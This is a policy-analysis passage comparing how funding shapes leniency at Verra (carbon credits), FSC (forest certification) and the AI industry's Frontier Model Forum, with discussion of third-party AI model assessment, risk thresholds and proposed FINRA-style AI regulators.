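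So large-scale over-crediting can occur where the rule-writer collects no levy, and its extent varies widely among projects that pay the same levy. Both findings suggest that unobservable baselines matter more than the standard-setter's fees. But fees may matter most where baselines are hardest to observe. Incentives can do little to change the figure when a meter shows that a landfill burned 60,000 tonnes. But if a forest project might have saved anything from 20,000 to 100,000 tonnes, everyone who earns more from a higher figure has a reason to favour the top of the range.

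The developer has by far the strongest reason to want more credits. At $5 a credit, claiming 100,000 tonnes instead of 60,000 brings it another $200,000, while Verra's levy rises by $9,200. Outsiders also wrote the four forest methodologies. West and colleagues list a carbon finance firm, a group called Avoided Deforestation Partners, the consultant Lucio Pedroni, and the developer Wildlife Works with ecoPartners. The methodologies vary in strictness. One requires developers to use the lower end of a statistical forecast when deforestation is rising, while another sets no numerical limit on how much a comparison area may differ from the project. Verra's levy can help explain why it accepted the laxer rules, but not why it also accepted the stricter ones. It seems more likely that Verra accepted what outsiders submitted than that it set out to maximise credits.

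Only three of the 44 projects that Swinfield and colleagues studied used the methodology with the loosest requirement for comparison areas. Thirty used one of the two methodologies that let developers choose the software for predicting where deforestation would happen. Swinfield and colleagues conclude that assessment by people without a conflict of interest is critical but insufficient. Because even a neutral assessor can make a bad forecast, they want registries to issue credits only after comparing each project with a credible control area.

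### Verra after the market fell

On 18 January 2023, the *Guardian* alleged that most of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. Verra disputed this in a technical review of the underlying studies. Trade in voluntary carbon credits fell from $1.9 billion in 2022 to $723 million in 2023, and Swinfield and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the controversy over forest credits. Buyers evidently react to bad news, as the reputation argument requires, and Verra's losses show that their reaction harmed it.

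Verra then made several changes. In November 2023 it introduced VM0048, a forest methodology that gives developers an allocation of deforestation data for their area instead of having them draw up their own forecasts. It also changed its risk rules so that every forest project has to set aside a minimum share of its credits. It introduced new sanctions for auditors and sought compensation for excess credits at Kariba and C-Quest, and it has since moved to a fifth version of its main programme.

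The new forest methodology is the best evidence that Verra will give up revenue for accuracy. Suppose a project covering 400,000 hectares has been earning 400,000 credits a year, and the new baseline cuts that to 100,000. Verra would lose $69,000 a year in levies at the current rate. The $110,000 it charges for the deforestation data would cover that loss for about nineteen months. Verra says work on the methodology began around 2021, when its levy income was at its peak and before the market fell.

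But Verra was slow. Researchers had reported systematic over-crediting in its Brazilian forest projects by 2020, and in 2023 it gave existing projects until 2025 to adopt new baselines. By May 2023 it had issued 445 million credits to 97 forest projects, which would have brought in about $44 million at the illustrative 10-cent levy used for Kariba. By the time the new methodology arrived, many buyers had stopped trusting the old credits, so Verra had less to lose by replacing them. In the reputation model, a standard-setter gains nothing from laxity once buyers know about it, so one that cared only about money might have waited just as long and then made the same change.

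The faster reviews that began after Verra's losses are more ambiguous evidence. They could reflect pressure for more volume, since quicker approvals bring in levies sooner. They could also result from better rules, because reviewers have less to read when they no longer have to assess a developer's own forecast. Comparing the share of claimed tonnes that reviewers rejected in similar projects before and after the change would help settle this.

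The record looks to me like a late correction that falling demand made easier, though the new forest rules show some real discipline.

Verra has also become less conciliatory since ICVCM approved those rules. In 2023 it told the Berkeley researchers that they and Verra agreed on much. In late 2024, four of ICVCM's advisers objected to the approval based on deforestation figures from 54 countries, but Verra complained of critics who relied on "philosophical rhetoric" instead of evidence. Carbon Pulse's *Verra refutes experts' critiques on its REDD+ method being granted CCP status* (2024) reports that Verra called the scrutiny "flawed and inaccurate".

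The grant-funded ICVCM has checked whether Verra and six other carbon programmes still meet its criteria. In its first annual assurance report, ICVCM (2025) found no systemic failure up to August 2025. It conducted 13 investigations, four of them after formal complaints, and was satisfied with how the programmes had resolved the problems. It also checked nearly 92 million labelled credits in the registries and found labelling mistakes on fewer than 100.

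This is reassuring about the programmes' procedures, but it is little evidence that the credits are real. ICVCM worked from documents, and it states that its review doesn't vouch for individual credits. It also had trouble finding public evidence that programmes routinely supervise their auditors. It mostly found action taken after something had gone wrong, such as suspending an auditor. Routine supervision costs money and may reduce the number of credits, so a programme funded by levies has two financial reasons to neglect it. But some programmes may supervise their auditors routinely without publishing the records.

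### How strict FSC could afford to be

Economists have better data on how strictness affects participation in forest certification. FSC publishes summaries of its audits, and Isman (2023), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, collected over 6,000 yearly observations of forests in the Americas and Asia that held an FSC certificate at some point between 2015 and 2019. Isman used them to estimate how strict each auditor was and how much forest managers would pay for a lenient one.

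Under the same conditions, the most lenient of the auditors reported about a third as many violations as the strictest. An inspection by FSC's accreditor was associated with an auditor reporting twice as many violations. On average, managers would pay over $4,000 extra, about 40% of the average audit fee, for an auditor who reported one standard deviation fewer violations. Many stayed with a stricter auditor anyway, because changing auditors was also expensive.

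Isman then simulated what would happen if FSC forced the most lenient auditors to become stricter. As the minimum strictness increased, total quality first rose and then fell. To see why, suppose 100 forests hold certificates and auditors make each one correct two violations, for a total of 200. If stricter auditors make each forest correct four violations and 20 forests drop out, the total rises to 320. If they make each forest correct eight but only 30 forests stay, the total falls to 240. In Isman's simulation, total quality stayed above its present level until the minimum strictness had risen by about 250%.

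A standard-setter that cared only about fees would set its standard well below the level that best protects forests. If each forest in the example paid $1,000, the first tightening of the standard would cut income from $100,000 to $80,000, even though the forests would be better off. A large certified area isn't always a sign of low standards, however, because a very strict label that hardly anyone joins may protect less forest than a looser one with more members.

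Isman's results suggest that FSC has room to be stricter. Barring the most lenient auditor would reduce participation by almost 6% but raise total quality by 2.5%. Isman measures quality by the violations that auditors report and owners must then correct, so the 2.5% gain reflects better compliance and doesn't directly measure forest health.

FSC's direct income from forests can hardly explain why it tolerates such auditors. It had certified 171 million hectares by 2025. Even if it charged the plantation rate on every hectare, it would collect about $3.4 million a year. Losing 6% of that would cost it roughly $205,000, or 0.3% of what the administration fee raised in 2024. However, if certified wood became scarce, some of the mills and printers that pay most of the fee might give up their certificates. FSC may also worry about lawsuits from auditors, or may not know which auditors are lenient.

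### Intact forests and the rival label

In 2014 FSC changed its standard to protect large areas of forest that roads and logging haven't yet broken up. To be certified, a company now has to leave at least 80% of such forest within its concession in its natural state. This change suggests that revenue doesn't govern FSC's rules, since it requires companies to give up production, and those with the most intact forest have the most to lose.

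Isman and co-authors compared concessions that contained intact forest with concessions that didn't, before and after the change. In Russia, those with intact forest became less likely than the others to obtain or keep a certificate. The rule therefore reduced participation in FSC somewhat, as the critics' revenue equation predicts. The benefit is less clear, because the study found signs that the rule helped to preserve intact forest in certified concessions, but no reduction in tree loss within that forest.

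FSC may have accepted this loss because timber interests can't outvote its environmental and social members. Verra has no comparable membership that can impose a costly rule on it.

In 2022, FSC's members also voted to allow certification of plantations on land that owners had cleared of natural forest between 1994 and 2020, if those responsible repair the harm. The old rules had mostly excluded these plantations. A critic could call the change a concession to growth because it makes more land eligible. Supporters could answer that it gives companies a reason to restore forest they would not otherwise have restored.

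The total certified area is weak evidence of whether the rules have become stricter or looser. It had passed 200 million hectares before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when FSC stopped Russian and Belarusian wood from being sold as certified. The rise to 171 million in 2025 was therefore a partial recovery, and the earlier peak came after the intact-forest rule.

FSC's main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), recognises national schemes and covers a larger area. European forest owners founded it in 1999, largely as an alternative to FSC. If competition had lowered standards, we would expect FSC's rules to have moved closer to PEFC's. The intact-forest rule instead moved them further away. Isman still describes FSC's standard as the most demanding, and lawyers, forest scientists and environmental groups agree.

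There is also some evidence that FSC led rival schemes to raise their standards. In *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010), Christine Overdevest argued that environmental groups' public comparisons with FSC pushed the American industry's own scheme to tighten its rules. That scheme, which PEFC now recognises, began in the 1990s with companies reporting on themselves and later added outside audits. Large retailers and other buyers could also compare the labels, something carbon buyers have found much harder.

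PEFC may still limit how strict FSC can be, because a company that leaves FSC can switch to PEFC instead of giving up certification. Isman's simulations allow for this by treating other labels as one of the options open to forests that drop out. But Isman could not estimate how strict PEFC's auditors are, because PEFC doesn't publish their results.

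## Whether funding by AI companies makes the Frontier Model Forum lenient

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't certify anything, so it can't lose income the way FSC can when mills switch to a rival label, or the way Verra does when it credits fewer tonnes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier AI models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It publishes voluntary guidance on how to test such models, for instance for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and on what to do if the tests find a danger.

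A stricter guideline could still cost the Forum the goodwill of the companies that pay its dues and fill its board.

### Six members and one source of income

The Frontier Model Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations. It describes itself as an industry-supported nonprofit funded by fees from its member firms, with a board of their representatives, and says it does not lobby. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Dues made up all but $1,096 of its revenue in the year to June 2024, according to its tax return for that year, which the website Siviq reproduces.

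Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and the Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, announces no new members after them. The annual report lists six directors, one from each member company. In November 2026 the Forum released a system for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Five members supplied statements of support for *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, but Meta did not. The missing statement may mean nothing, but it makes Meta's current membership less certain than the others'.

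The Forum doesn't publish what each member pays. Equal dues of $500,000 would account for the $2 million if four founders paid, and for the $3 million if six members paid. The tax return shows $500,000 still owed to the Forum in June 2024, which could be one founder's late payment. These figures are consistent with equal dues but don't prove that members pay the same amount.

On that assumption, the $500,000 dues are trivial to the member. Thomas (2026), a law graduate who has researched AI governance, suggests in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the dues would pay for one for six months. But they make up a sixth of the Forum's budget, whereas even a large carbon project supplies under 1% of Verra's. The Forum ended its first year with net assets of $974,676, enough for about four months if it spent at the rate of its 2025 revenue.

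A member of the Frontier Model Forum may not be able to leave at short notice. On a 2024 version of its *Membership* page, the Forum asked companies to commit to at least three years of financial support. If that term began the day Amazon and Meta joined, it will end for them in May 2027.

The members also have direct control, since each voting member appoints one director, according to the tax return. The return counts four of the five directors at the time as independent, apparently the four who worked for AI companies. Independence on this form mostly means that the Forum itself doesn't pay the director, so the fifth was presumably Chris Meserole, the Forum's salaried executive director. Four of the six company directors in the later annual report have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles.

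Admitting a member is the closest the Forum comes to certifying anyone. Admission requires a track record of safety, including published guidelines for evaluating risks and a review process that can delay a model's release. The Forum has a small incentive to admit more members, because a seventh would probably bring in another $500,000. It doesn't seem to have acted on that incentive, since it has announced no new member in over two years.

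### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool for outside research. The fund's supporters include the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Because some of the money comes from outside the member companies, counting it in the Forum's budget would make the Forum look less dependent on its members than it is. The Forum's tax return for its first year records no contributions received and no grants paid, so its accounts evidently didn't include the fund then.

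The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to another 11 recipients.

Some of this work could cause trouble for the companies, which counts in the Forum's favour. One grant helped the research group SecureBio build a 322-question test on practical problems in virology. If a model scores highly, its developer may have to add safeguards or restrict it, and SecureBio has made the test available to regulators as well as companies.

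However, the change of manager moves control of the fund from an outsider, Meridian, to an organisation whose board the companies appoint. Researchers who test the companies' models and hope for a second grant may keep this in mind, even if no director ever looks at an application.

### What the members might want

Leniency is easy to recognise in a carbon methodology because it produces extra tonnes. Voluntary guidance could be lenient in several ways. It might define danger so loosely that a developer can decide afterwards whether its model counts as dangerous. It might recommend outside review only where the developer finds it useful, or describe tests at length without specifying what should happen when a model fails one. Guidance can also come so late that companies have already settled on their own practices.

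The argument that the Forum will be lenient starts with its board. Suppose the six members would accept at most 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days of outside testing, respectively, before releasing a model. The Forum could then recommend at most 10 days if all six must agree, or 30 if four votes are enough.

Replacing the dues with a foundation grant would change neither figure, because the same six directors would still be voting. If the Forum instead kept the dues but appointed an independent board, and that board chose 40 days, three members would object. If all three left, the Forum would lose $1.5 million, half its income. The members' control of the board and the Forum's dependence on their dues would each keep the recommendation low, so removing only one might achieve little.

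Defenders can point first to the AI companies' expertise. Few outsiders have tested frontier models in depth, and even fewer know how the companies' safeguards work. A standard-setter without access to that knowledge might write rules that are strict but useless.

The companies also share a reputation, much as nuclear utilities did after Three Mile Island. If one company's model helped someone attack a hospital, regulators would scrutinise all of them. Members acted on this shared interest in March 2025, when they signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. But the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme suggested that fear of shared blame works best on failures everyone can see. If a developer's weak tests miss a dangerous capability, no company's reputation suffers until someone uses it.

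Rivalry is another reason for strictness, but a weak one for the Forum, whose guidance is voluntary. Thomas argues that developers want regulators to scrutinise their competitors, and that because each binding rule costs some firms more than others, at least one firm will always gain from enforcing it. A careful company gains little by persuading the Forum to recommend something its less careful competitors can ignore.

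That would change if governments copied the guidance into law, which is plausible. The Forum has commented on drafts from the US standards agency NIST, and in June 2026 it testified before a House subcommittee on AI security. If that happened, leading companies would have a reason to make their existing practices the standard. The guidance would then be stricter than lagging companies want, but it would require nothing the leading ones don't already do.

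These interests suggest that the Forum should be strongest on threats from outsiders and weakest on checks of its own members.

### Outside assessment in three documents

The jailbreak framework deals with outsiders and is fairly concrete. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is for an attacker to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened the framework to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, it will be clear to everyone that the framework needs work.

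The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives guidance on checking the Forum's own members and distinguishes three purposes for an assessment. An assessor can confirm a developer's own results, perhaps by repeating its tests. An assessor can also probe a model with different methods, including deliberate attacks on its safeguards. Or it can supply expertise that the developer lacks, in which case it helps with the company's assessment more than it checks it.

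Much of the Forum's advice is good. The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results fall just short of a danger threshold, where a developer has most reason to want a particular answer. It warns reviewers about companies that treat an absence of evidence as proof of safety. It also admits that safety training "often creates only shallow modifications", leaving harmful abilities accessible. A trade body that only wanted to reassure the public would probably have left out that admission.

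But the Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. For open-ended testing, it even allows the "third party" to be the developer's own staff, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. The European Commission published it in July 2025, less than four weeks before the Forum's report. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test such a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

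Thomas's plan is even stricter. It would create an AI self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | EU code | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders assess the model? | No, the developer decides | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, even for models that only the developer uses |
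| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | The developer | The self-regulatory body, which uses its own staff |
| Who pays? | Left to future work | Left to the developer and the assessor | Companies that sell computing power, through a compulsory charge |
| What do outsiders learn? | Left to future work | The regulator gets a full report, and the public gets a summary where reducing the risk requires one | Little detail on publishing results |
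| What follows a failure? | The findings inform the developer's decision | The developer may not proceed until it judges the risks acceptable | The model can't be deployed, and serious violations can bring suspension or fines |

The Forum's text is the most lenient of the three on whether to have an assessment and on what follows a failure. It is no more lenient than the EU code on who chooses the assessor. That choice matters because evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings suggests that assessors go easier on clients who choose and pay them. Under the EU code, a developer could still choose a different evaluator next time if the first one reports bad news.

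The Forum has done a little more on publication than the table shows. In March 2025 it proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: what companies should tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep to themselves. The tiers reflect the members' preliminary thinking, and some secrecy is justified when a test result might help someone make a pathogen. But the companies also benefit commercially from keeping bad results private, so an outsider would be a better judge of where each result belongs.

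Outside proposals also call for much more access than the Forum does. The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", partly to protect trade secrets. *Frontier AI auditing* recommends deep access to non-public information, continuous monitoring, and graded levels of assurance so readers know how thorough an audit was.

### Where the danger line falls

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys how the Forum's members decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards. They generally use two thresholds. When a model reaches the first, such as expert ability in biology that could help someone make a weapon, the developer has to assess it more closely and perhaps protect it better. The developer uses the second to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

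The Forum puts no agreed number on either threshold. It says that developers focus on severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, but have no standard numerical definition. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, by comparison, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The two definitions serve different purposes, but the law shows that a numerical threshold is possible. The EU code doesn't set a common threshold either, since it asks for measurable risk tiers but lets each company define its own.

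Choosing what to compare a new model with is harder. A developer can measure the model's risk against a fixed date, such as 2023, or measure only how much risk it adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that the second method could lead to "risk creep". If each new model were allowed to raise the total risk by up to 5%, ten releases at that limit would raise it by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A fixed baseline would prevent this, but it could hold back a careful company while careless ones carried on.

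As of June 2025, the members' frameworks all took into account what other developers did or what tools already existed. OpenAI could relax a safeguard if a rival had released a similar system without one, though it had to say so publicly and confirm that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. Google wrote that its use of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessments but reserved the right to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon considered what a model added beyond existing tools.

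The Forum called the question open rather than recommending one of these approaches. It suggested, as one possibility, that developers keep their standards as stringent as the current industry baseline. Such a standard can weaken without any company violating it, because the baseline falls whenever enough companies relax their own.

### Why the gap doesn't prove that money caused it

These two reports look much like what a member-controlled body would write if its members wanted flexibility, but other causes would produce similar reports.

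One explanation that doesn't depend on funding is that the Forum set out to describe practice, and a survey of optional practices will describe them as optional. The Forum says its report on outside assessment covers current and emerging approaches, does not prescribe standards and excludes tests of legal compliance. Company practice varied at the time. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares companies' safety frameworks with international standards for managing risk, mentions outside assessment as a feature of only some of the frameworks.

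The Forum does not say what happens after a model fails a test, and competition law may be as much the reason as the Forum's funding. If six rivals agreed not to release any model that failed a certain test, they might be accused of conspiring to restrict supply. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety, which would be unnecessary if companies could already agree on such rules without legal risk.

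The Forum also lacks any power to punish. Five of its six members, all except Meta, signed the EU code with its requirement for outside evaluators, so they could accept a stricter rule when a regulator backed it. A foundation-funded institute with no legal authority might also have settled for the wording "where appropriate". But the Forum's members can't easily argue that a general requirement for outside testing was impractical in August 2025, because most of them had just accepted one in Europe.

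The Forum's record on delay is mixed. By July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, which is a lot for an organisation of its size. In its report on outside assessment, it promised a follow-up that would relate its terms to established standards for testing and accreditation. A year later its publications page listed no such document, although the Forum had published six briefs and another technical report in 2026. One of those briefs was about adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Members have a commercial as well as a safety interest in stopping this. A small staff has to put some work off, but the Forum's funding may still influence which work it does first.

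Drafts would be better evidence than finished texts. If staff had proposed compulsory outside testing and the board had removed it, we would know that the members had made the guidance more lenient, but not whether they could have done so without funding the Forum. Public comments on the jailbreak framework could provide more limited evidence. The Forum is accepting them until 21 December 2026 and will review them "in consultation with our members". If it publishes all the comments and explains its decisions, readers will be able to see whether it rejected proposals for stricter ratings more often than proposals for looser ones.

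### How other assessors earn their living

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, relies on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it needs the companies to give it early access to their models, and it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. A developer that disliked a report could refuse to share its next model, which wouldn't reduce METR's income but would leave it with less to test.

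The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which produced *Frontier AI auditing*, also relies on donations. It works on how audits should be done but doesn't sell them, so no client can reward it for a favourable verdict. It has an interest in persuading people that audits are necessary, but that gives it little reason to make them lenient.

Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) notes that the British government funds the country's AI Security Institute. The institute therefore depends on ministers rather than developers for money, and taxpayers gain nothing when a model passes its tests. But it has to negotiate for access much as METR does, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may not want the institute to be too unpopular with them.

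Companies can also get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The company picks and pays its auditor, as a sawmill does under FSC. But the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes the standard, doesn't charge a fee for each certificate and earns money partly by selling copies of its standards, so it has less to gain than FSC when another company passes. The audit checks whether a company has suitable procedures for managing AI, but a company with such procedures can still release a dangerous model.

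Developers' payments are only part of the problem. Every assessor that needs permission to see a developer's model depends on that developer to some extent, however the assessor is funded. A law requiring developers to grant access could remove that dependence.

### Who would pay for compulsory testing

In 2026 several people proposed giving an industry body real powers over frontier AI, and most modeled it on FINRA. In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American standards body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, described that body as following FINRA's industry-funded design. Thomas reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, under which the new regulator would answer to the SEC.

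FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, over 400 times the Forum's revenue in 2025, comes from industry fees, according to Lawfare. A brokerage firm that objects to a rule can't resign, because every broker has to belong. FINRA is therefore as dependent on industry money as the Forum but much less exposed to threats to withhold it. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

Supporters of industry funding mostly defend it on practical grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that member fees could pay for evaluators and testing equipment without waiting for Congress to approve the money each year. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* adds that a private body could pay market wages, which government salary rules don't allow. It concedes that the industry might capture such a body, but replies that companies already influence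 AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see. Its plan would give every member firm a seat on the board alongside independent directors.

Thomas would go further in separating money from control. The companies would jointly elect a few directors instead of each appointing one, and independent directors would outnumber the company-elected ones by two or three. He would collect the money from companies that provide computing power, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. If they sold $100 billion of computing a year, a 0.1% charge would raise $100 million, enough to hire 100 engineers at his benchmark salary.

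He expects this to dilute the influence of any single developer. It would for Anthropic and OpenAI, which buy much of their computing power from others. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Forum members and among the largest sellers of computing power, so companies that the body was supposed to supervise would still pay much of the bill. The more important safeguard is that they would have to pay regardless of what the body decided.

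A compulsory charge might not persuade other countries. A Lawfare podcast discussed whether America's allies would accept an industry-funded American body as an international standard-setter. Those allies might reasonably worry more about who appoints its directors than about who funds it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. By the autumn, they were planning something weaker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they hope to launch the authority by early 2027, without government oversight. It would reportedly set standards for testing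 models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

The reports also don't explain who would pay. FINRA's example suggests that the companies would pay fees, but FINRA can collect fees because brokers need its permission to trade. Without a law, a developer could leave the new authority and keep releasing models. If the authority charged auditors for certification, it would also have a financial incentive to approve more of them, which the Forum has so far avoided. The developers who founded the authority would presumably be the auditors' main customers.
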